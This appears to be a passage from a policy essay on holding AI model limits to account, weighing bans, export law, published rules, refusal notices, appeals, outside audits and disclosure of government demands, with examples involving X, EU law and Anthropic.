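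Tech Policy Press argues that governments should still try to ban models that fail a mandatory safety review, since the review means little if those models can stay in circulation. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that people share published weights worldwide within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. His objection is about right for an image generator that runs on a home computer, but it is too pessimistic for a large model, which most people use through a hosting company that a government can fine.

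Export law is the wrong tool for most harmful content. A pupil who makes a fake image of a classmate isn't exporting anything, and small image generators don't need the chips whose export governments control. Domestic law can already apply to the businesses that nudify services depend on.

### Holding the decision-maker to account

Whoever sets the limits will sometimes get them wrong, so people need ways to find out and object. The five main ways each reveal something different, and a company or government can weaken any of them without openly abandoning it.

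| Device | What it lets people find out | What can make it worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | What a model should refuse | Wording so vague that it could cover anything |
| Notice of refusals | That a rule stopped the request | A weaker or slanted answer that users mistake for the best available |
| Appeal | Whether someone else would decide differently | Sending the complaint back to the team that made the decision |
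| Outside audit | How often the limits fail, and whom they hurt | A company that picks the auditor or withholds data |
| Disclosure of government demands | Who asked for a limit | Secrecy orders, or pressure that leaves no written record |

Published rules impose little burden, but a legislature that wants better ones faces a constitutional problem. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating the contents of the documents that set out companies' values for their models raises First Amendment problems. Even laws that compel disclosure can fail in court. In 2024, a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that required social networks to report how they handled categories such as hate speech.

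Anthropic tells users when a filter has blocked their request to Fable and passed it to a weaker model, which is a useful form of notice. EU law requires more of social networks, which must explain why they removed a post, hear the user's complaint and take part in disputes before an independent body. These rights don't clearly extend to a chatbot's refusal, because it doesn't remove a post.

Giving users a full right to appeal every refusal would be expensive. In the earlier example, a filter wrongly blocked five million requests a day. If one user in 1,000 appealed and each case took ten minutes, a company would need about 100 people working eight-hour days to hear the appeals. Appeals are better suited to decisions with lasting effects, such as a ban, a rejected application for more access or a report to the police. Audits suit ordinary refusals, because an auditor can examine thousands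 of them at once and check whether sex educators or Turkish dissidents fare worse than other users.

Audits are also the only measure in the table that does much for victims. A woman depicted in a sexual deepfake made no request, so she gets no notice and has no refusal to appeal. Outside auditors protect her by testing whether a company's generator will make nude images of a stranger and publishing the result. This requires access, which companies do not always grant. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

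Disclosure of government demands is the weakest of the five in practice, because it usually depends on the company that received the demand. The public learned about the June order because Anthropic announced it the same evening, and could read the letter because Bloomberg published it four days later. Anthropic could hardly have hidden the loss of two models, but if an official had asked it to stop helping with one political subject in one country, and it had quietly agreed, users there could not have told the resulting refusals from any others.
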